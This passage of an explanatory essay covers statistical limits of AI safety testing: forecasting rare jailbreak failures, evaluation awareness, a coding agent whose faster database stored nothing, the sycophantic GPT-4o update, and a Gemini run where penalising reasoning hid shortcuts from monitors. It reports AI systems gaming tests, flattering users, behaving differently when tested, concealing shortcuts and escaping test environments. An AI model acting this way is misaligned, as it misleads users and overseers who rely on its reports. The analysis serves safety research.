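*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. The theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), should lie close to a straight line:

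log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The riskiest of *n* prompts should be roughly the one that only 1 in *n* exceeds, so they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives:

*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints log *n* − *b*, which does not follow from the line before it.) Turning the score back into a probability gives the forecast.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −3.32 and *b* ≈ −14.28. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the number of zeros in the odds.

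| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast implies that at least one of a million users will probably find a prompt that triggers a failure about a third of the time.

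Jones and colleagues checked the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

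The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low makes a dangerous model look safe, while one that is too high usually leads only to extra caution.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, although it could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, and the average forecast error was only 0.17 powers of ten. They did not test forecasts for billions of prompts, because checking them would have required running that many.

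### When the highest scores mislead

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives two reasons these forecasts can be wrong. The first is luck in which prompts end up in the test set, which tends to make the forecast too high when there are ten scores. The second is that the points may lie on a curve instead of a line. If risk rises faster than the line, the forecast will be too low.

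The most serious problem is that the tests may omit a kind of prompt. Suppose a model behaves well in ordinary conversation but is unreliable in a rare dialect, and none of the 1,000 test prompts is in that dialect. The ten highest scores then come only from ordinary conversation, so fitting a line to them, however carefully, will not reveal that the model is unreliable in the dialect.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts based on real prompts underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tested. They took toxic messages that people had sent to a chatbot and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten). They were extrapolating to only about eight times as many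 prompts, so the good results that Jones and colleagues got on computer-written prompts may not carry over to what people actually type.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that its worst scores fall on the line that its ordinary scores predict, while discouraging it from becoming riskier. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with hidden traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced it by a factor of about 3. The idea is promising, but a developer would have to trust that the training had also worked on kinds of prompt it did not include.

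### Measuring rare answers directly

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured rare answers instead of extrapolating to them. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When they took only each model's single most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they took 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

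Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to produce a less safe version, sampled answers from that version and then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

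Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it half the time. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no harmful answer in 500 tries. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

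The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This is a minor concern if the model only writes text that nobody will use, but a serious one if it is an agent with access to real systems.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Even a very accurate estimate of that probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability for the same prompt worded differently.

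### Estimating failures of a new type

All these methods require the tester to know what kind of failure to look for. The Good–Turing estimate says something about types that have not turned up yet. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once:

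chance that the next trial shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of trials

Suppose testers run an agent 1,000 times and sort the outcomes. In 940 runs nothing goes wrong, in 48 the agent fails in ways that appear more than once, and in 12 it fails in a way seen in no other run. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new type of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent. Over the next 100 runs, the chance of at least one new type is about 70 per cent.

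A list of known failures can help us estimate the chance of an unknown one. Of the 1,000 runs, 12 had an outcome that appeared in no other run. If we set aside one run at random, there is therefore a 12 in 1,000 chance that its outcome is missing from the other 999. The next run is in nearly the same position, so its chance of producing a new outcome is about the same. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes a more general result, which also covers the chance that the next observation will be something already seen once, twice or any other number of times.

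The estimate is rough in a small sample. Twelve is a small count, and another 1,000 runs could easily have produced 8 or 16. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however the types are distributed. For *N* trials and 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most:

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln 80 / *N*)

For 1,000 trials this comes to about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from zero to about 17 per cent. The error will usually be much smaller, but a tester would need about 260,000 trials to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point.

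Testers also have to decide what counts as a type. If they record "deleted a mailbox" and "deleted a calendar" separately, they may have two types that each appear once. If they record both as "deleted user data", they have one type that appears twice, and the estimated chance of a surprise falls although the agent hasn't changed. A fair comparison between two systems needs the same categories for both.

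If all 1,000 runs go well, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and relying on it would obviously be overconfident. The rule of three is better in that case because it still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. Good–Turing is most useful when testing keeps turning up new kinds of failure, because many failures seen only once are a sign that the list of known failures is far from complete. But it does not predict what the next new failure will be or how much harm it will do.

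### How attackers and updates break the estimates

The rule of three, the extreme value forecast and the Good–Turing estimate all assume that the tests are independent draws, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. The extreme value forecast also assumes that the straight-line trend holds. Each of these assumptions can fail for a language model.

Tests are often not independent of one another. A team might produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals. If the model treats every version of an original alike, the team has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

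Developers can make tests more like real use by taking prompts from past conversations. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common a behaviour will be, but these estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. Past conversations also leave out new ways people will use the model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

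An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that prompts in real use resemble the test prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model help with a crime. Three million random prompts would probably not include it, and ordinary users would seldom type it. But an attacker can search for it, use it repeatedly and post it online for others to copy. The failure rate on random prompts would still be 1 in 100 million, but the model would fail more often in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust to the model, and they suggest repeating the forecast on real traffic after release. This could reveal that an attack is spreading, but only after somebody has used it.

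If a developer fixes a bug after three million clean tests, all of those tests were run on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system, and that only a long new period without failures seems able to restore confidence. Most changes to ordinary software leave most of the program alone, so the old tests keep some of their value. It is harder to say this of a language model. Betley and colleagues trained one to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects, so repeating only the coding tests would have missed the problem.

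### What an average score hides

Even a test of common failures can mislead if it reports only an average. Two assistants might each answer 98 per cent of requests correctly, but one always fails on the same kind of request, such as those involving maps, while the other fails at random. The owner of the first can stop using it for maps, but the owner of the second has to check every answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four similar questions. The researchers put each question to each of 18 models six times, then estimated from the results how often a model would get 16 out of 16 if it answered all four questions in a family four times each.

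The table shows five of the models. The last column is the 16-out-of-16 score each model would have had if its errors had been independent, calculated from its single-try score.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
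| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 percentage points on a single try but by more than 29 on consistency. All 18 models gave at least one correct answer out of 16 on at least 98.5 per cent of the families, so they were nearly always able to answer correctly but often did not.

All five models did better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A single test will expose the first kind of question but may easily miss the second.

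A model's success on one question also did little to predict its success on the other three in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4 per cent if its results on the four had been unrelated, close to its actual 80.5. But different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Asking a second model to check the first may therefore help less than you would expect from their separate scores.

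These scores probably exaggerate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong at least once, and did not let the models use tools. Individual people were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the 136 original questions used to build the families, even after the researchers had removed questions that too many people missed. Nobody asked people the same thing repeatedly, so the study can't show whether they are more consistent than the models.

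About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones. A developer who tested longer reasoning only on text would have greatly overestimated how much it helped with images.

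### Weighting failures by how often people ask

An average can also mislead by giving rare and common requests the same weight. For this reason, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 benchmarks, weights the requests that a model does not refuse by how common they are in real use.

The review's summary table for Claude 3 Haiku swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. The earlier figure of about 9,000 unrefused requests per million for sexual content relied on that table. The correct rate, listed in the review's detailed results, gives about 11,500.

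| Category | Refused in tests | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about 4 percentage points apart, but the model would let through nearly ten times as many requests for sexual content. The shares come from a single collection of chatbot conversations, whose users may not be typical, as the review acknowledges. A service for schools or hospitals would have to use its own figures.

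The weighting doesn't correct for a small number of tests. Claude 3 Sonnet, another model in the review, refused every self-harm request, so its weighted figure is zero. The self-harm scores are all multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests about 90 test requests. By the rule of three, 90 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.3 per cent, which after weighting is 17 unrefused requests per million. That is higher than the estimate of 11 for Claude 3 Haiku, so we can't conclude from Sonnet's perfect score that it is safer than Haiku.

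The potential harm from a failure also depends on how many people use the model. In an illustration about American teenagers who ask for help after a suicide attempt that caused an injury, the review found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. But it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 46,000 such interactions a month and Claude Sonnet 5 about 2,300. After allowing for severity and for how poor the answers were, it put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. These estimates depend on survey data and an assumed frequency of use, so they are more useful for deciding where to look first than for counting injuries.

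The review also gives an illustrative estimate of what copyright failures could cost a medium-sized service. It multiplies the failure rate on copyright tests (0.6 per cent) by the share of requests in which people try to get a model to break its rules (1 per cent), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (0.2 per cent), the number of requests a year (3.65 million) and a typical award ($31,591). The result is roughly $10,000 a year.

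Even as an illustration, that figure is probably too low, because it uses the typical award, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale and not the average. Most awards are modest, but a few run into millions of dollars and raise the average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year. Most of that cost would come from a few very large awards, which a service might not face for many years.

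## Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in use

Even if developers could run enough tests to remove the uncertainty from small samples, they would know only how often a system fails its tests, not how often it will fail in use. A test may measure something other than what people want from the system, or run under conditions that differ from those in use. An AI model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Training a model to do well on a measure can also make that measure misleading.

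### A database that stored nothing

At a conference in 2026, the computer scientist Ion Stoica described a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the agent made the database about six times faster and passed the tests, but the database had stopped storing data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program could recalculate each one when needed.

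*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, uses the case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap, where "model" means a picture of the environment and not an AI model, is the difference between the conditions testers assume and the conditions in which people will use the system. The benchmark's values were predictable, unlike those that real users supply.

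They also describe an evaluation gap, in which a program breaks its written requirements under the assumed conditions and the test misses it, usually because testers did not try every case. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems from which reviewers had removed the vague ones, yet 7.8 per cent of the solutions that passed failed the original developers' own tests. Unlimited testing could close the evaluation gap, but it would not narrow the requirement gap or the model gap.

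Krentsel and colleagues apply the distinction to several other cases, including two of the 2026 incidents.

| Case | Missing from the requirements | Wrong in the assumed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Database that stored nothing | It must keep any value a user supplies | Users' values are as predictable as the benchmark's |
| Program that balances work between parts of an AI model, and gave some parts none | Every part must receive work | Nothing |
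| Escape that reached Hugging Face | The agents must find the answers inside the test environment | The environment has no way out |
| Anthropic's break-ins | The model must stop if its surroundings contradict its instructions | The environment has no internet connection |

Unpredictable values in the benchmark would have exposed this trick. But an agent could then have kept the values in temporary memory, where a power cut would erase them, without breaking any written rule. Krentsel and colleagues point out that an instruction to "put and get values" doesn't require the values to survive a crash.

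Even careful people cannot avoid all such omissions by writing longer requirements, because people often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. A manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid one. Other expectations are so obvious that nobody thinks to write them down. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to require a database to store data.

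The best reply is that engineers have always worked with incomplete requirements and corrected them as failures came to light. For a narrow enough task, they can even close both gaps by stating the requirement exactly and testing every case. Suppose people want a circuit only to add two whole numbers from 0 to 255, starting again from 0 when the total passes 255. There are 65,536 pairs of numbers, so a tester can check them all. If people also care how hot the circuit gets, the gaps may open again.

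Krentsel and colleagues accept that the gaps are old and that people can narrow them, but argue that agents make them more dangerous. An experienced engineer would not hand in a database that stores nothing, even if the requirements allowed it. An agent may lack that common sense, and it can try far more solutions than a person could until one passes the tests. A second agent that checks the work against the same incomplete requirements may miss the same omission.

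Correcting requirements after each failure works well when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. It may also become harder over time, because the common omissions are fixed first. For example, the requirements might still omit whether deleted files should stay deleted after somebody restores a backup. More testing can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the owner wants.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

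On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT‑4o model that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The new version generally did well on fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real people, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI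 released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change alone could easily miss this combined effect.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so the risk was a known unknown.

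The A/B test is the most instructive part because it involved real people using the real product. But it recorded things like whether people liked an answer, while much of the harm depended on what they did afterwards. It also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded, so it was not an independent check. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

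Real use did reveal the problem within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Krentsel and colleagues recommend planning for such problems by releasing software in stages, first on recorded data, then to a small group and finally to everyone.

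Releasing in stages limits how many people a failure affects, but the GPT-4o update had already passed a stage with a small group of users. The method works if somebody measures the relevant harm, the harm appears before the next stage, and people can undo it. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not reverse any decisions people had already made on the new model's advice.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers and promised to let their doubts block a release even when the figures look good. This seems sensible, though hindsight makes it look easier than it is. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

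### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. An early sign appeared in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that somebody might have inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects later examples. In one set of tests in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs. Such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its system card, Anthropic's published report on testing the model.

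Counting remarks about being tested can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues questioned models directly. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody would use the output or score it, and calculated the share of answers that pointed to a test.

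AUROC, the statistic used to summarise the results, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large companies in the study did better than that company's older models. All three have since released newer models, which would probably do better still.

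A model with a high AUROC can still often mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment with two questions per record, six models classed real sessions of people using agents as tests about half the time.

To see how this affects test results, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 80 per cent of tests correctly, but also classifies half of all real conversations as tests.

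| | Conversations it takes for real | Conversations in which it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| In tests | 20% | 2% |
| In real use | 50% | 5% |

Misbehaviour is 2.5 times as common in real use as in the tests. Running a million more tests would only measure the 2 per cent rate in tests more precisely. If the model could always tell tests from real conversations, it would misbehave in none of the tests and in 10 per cent of real conversations.

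A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models, which outsiders can download and inspect. A simple detector could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. But on an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The internal signal on a particular question hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test. Benchmark questions differ in style from ordinary conversation, so the detector may have picked up style as well as any recognition of a test.

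The example assumed that recognising a test changes what a model does. The strongest objection is that it often doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1 per cent when the apparent setting changed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it don't always go together.

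Other experiments did find an effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises one in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. It is more dangerous when a model treats real systems as part of a simulation, as happened in the break-ins that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers. So a developer that knows its model recognises tests still can't correct the results by a fixed amount.

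A finding that 20 of 25 models behaved nearly the same in both settings is reassuring about those 20, but it gives weaker grounds for trusting the next model, especially if newer models recognise tests more often. Heidari and colleagues mention that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, for example by deleting the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model in the original conversation still affected whether the result looked like a test, even when they had replaced the last nine messages.

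### A penalty that changed the wording

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A school that rewards teachers for exam results may get better results without educating its pupils any better. The law applies especially strongly to AI models, because training adjusts a model in millions of small steps towards whatever its developer rewards.

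Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it to look for shortcuts, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product.

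During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number grew by 26 per cent, as the signs of shortcuts did.

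| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, cheating rose by a quarter and unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Somebody who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. Mentioned shortcuts fell much less than suspicious words did, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly.

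Google also looked at a comparable run in which the system that assigned rewards no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the conclusion that the penalty, rather than longer training alone, changed the wording. A single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

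The obvious remedy is to keep the measure out of training, and Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend a final test on cases the developer has withheld from earlier work. These precautions help but are easy to undermine. Google had penalised the reasoning by accident. A company that tries ten versions on its withheld cases and releases the one with the best score has also begun to select for performance on those cases, even if it never trains on them.

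### Whether proof could replace testing

Unlike a test, which covers one case at a time, a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. A program that could prove whether any given AI system was safe would therefore be very useful.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a universal checker of this kind. It applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

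Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever output a command to delete a file.

1. Take any program and call it Q. Write a second program that runs Q, ignores its output, and then outputs a delete command if Q finishes.
2. The second program outputs the command if Q finishes, and never does if Q runs forever. By examining the second program, the checker would therefore reveal whether Q finishes.
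3. No procedure can do this for every Q. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite, running forever if the answer was "finishes" and finishing if the answer was "runs forever".
4. The imagined checker therefore can't exist.

The third step is the halting problem, which goes back to work by Alan Turing in 1936.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it leaves open proofs about particular programs. Krentsel and colleagues mention several that engineers have completed, including one for seL4, the core of an operating system. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know". A language model with limits on the length of its prompts and answers always finishes, so in principle somebody could check it on every prompt, but there are too many to check in practice. With a vocabulary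 of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

A harder obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. To prove that GPT-4o was never sycophantic, someone would first need a definition of sycophancy that covers every conversation. Telling a grieving person that they did all they could may be kind and true, or it may be flattery, depending on what they did. People can often judge such cases one by one without being able to write down the rule they use.

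A proof can show that a program meets its written requirements if the proof's assumptions about the world hold. This closes the evaluation gap but not the other two. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a proof based on the wrong requirements or conditions "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively".

Even mathematicians can have trouble matching a formal statement to what they meant. Lorica describes a comparison between two versions of an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One was the written argument, and the other was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version relied on a stronger assumption in one place, so it proved a weaker result. The computer had therefore not checked the result as written, though the researchers did not conclude that the written proof was wrong.

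AI is making formal proofs easier to write, so the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove. Proofs are most promising for simple rules about the software around a model. "This program cannot send data to any address outside the list" is much easier to state exactly than "this assistant gives good advice". A proof of the first rule would still assume that the computer had no other connection to the outside.

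### Low risk because of limited ability

A developer may be able to avoid many of these problems by showing that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, however it behaves. This requires establishing an upper limit on the model's abilities, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can't do this. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers haven't found the right way to use it.

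In one computer security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating the 5 per cent as the limit of the model's ability would have been badly wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could in principle show whether people can misuse a model, if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. Testers might have that advantage if they have a version without safety training and attackers don't. But if the concern is a model acting for its own ends, the testers would have to use its abilities better than the model itself can. Testers also can't rely on weaker versions for a warning, because a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the milder ones that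 were expected to come first.

This argument is strongest against treating a failed task as proof that a model lacks an ability. Repeated failures by skilled testers to elicit the ability are still evidence, and so is a steady trend across models. METR (2026) used both kinds of evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results, but it judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its abilities seemed in line with the existing trend. Such a judgement is reasonable, but it could be wrong if the trend does not hold.

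Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some situations. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

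In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

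The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A current model's limited ability is a good reason to consider it safe, but that limit has to be established again for each stronger model. In November, METR reviewed a different part of the report, on AI that automates research, with much greater access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

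## How AI outputs turn known risks into unknown ones

An AI system's output can leave the people who rely on it knowing less about a risk than they did before. They often get no warning of how much is still uncertain, whereas a tester who has run too few tests can at least calculate it.

A known risk may become an unknown one when people still recognise it but can no longer estimate it. For example, an insurer may have good figures on mistakes at accountancy firms, but those figures will no longer apply if the firms all hand the same work to one AI model.

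People may also stop being aware that they lack information. Suppose an engineer has written "not known" beside the temperature at which a seal fails, then gets a wrong figure from a chatbot and crosses out the note. The seal's failure was a known unknown, but if the seal now fails at a temperature the engineer believes is safe, the failure will be unforeseen. This loss of awareness is usually harder to repair than a missing estimate, because the engineer no longer has a reason to look for the right figure.

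### Twenty gaps in a safety register

In a hypothetical example, a firm that stores industrial chemicals keeps a register of the facts its safety plan depends on. Twenty entries are marked "not known". The safety manager asks a language model to fill them in, and it returns 20 clear answers. Eight are right and 12 are wrong, but they look equally trustworthy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that say "not known" | 20 | 0 |
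| Entries with a right answer | 0 | 8 |
| Entries with a wrong answer | 0 | 12 |
| Entries that somebody still plans to look up | 20 | 0 |

The register now contains eight more correct answers, but the firm may be in more danger because it will act on the 12 wrong ones. Even the correct answers hardly count as knowledge in Faulkner and colleagues' sense, because the manager has no better grounds for believing them than the wrong ones.

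A short check would probably reveal the problem. If the manager looks up three of the answers at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 95 per cent. If a better model gets 18 of the 20 right, the same check has only a 28 per cent chance of finding an error. The better model causes far less damage, but the manager is more likely to check three answers, find nothing wrong and trust the rest.

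### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking a model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper traces such errors first to pretraining. Anyone can use a language model to classify statements as valid or erroneous by checking whether it gives each one a high enough probability. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier mislabels statements from an equal mix of valid ones and errors. The classifier can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it often can't tell a true date from a false one, and the model will often write a false one.

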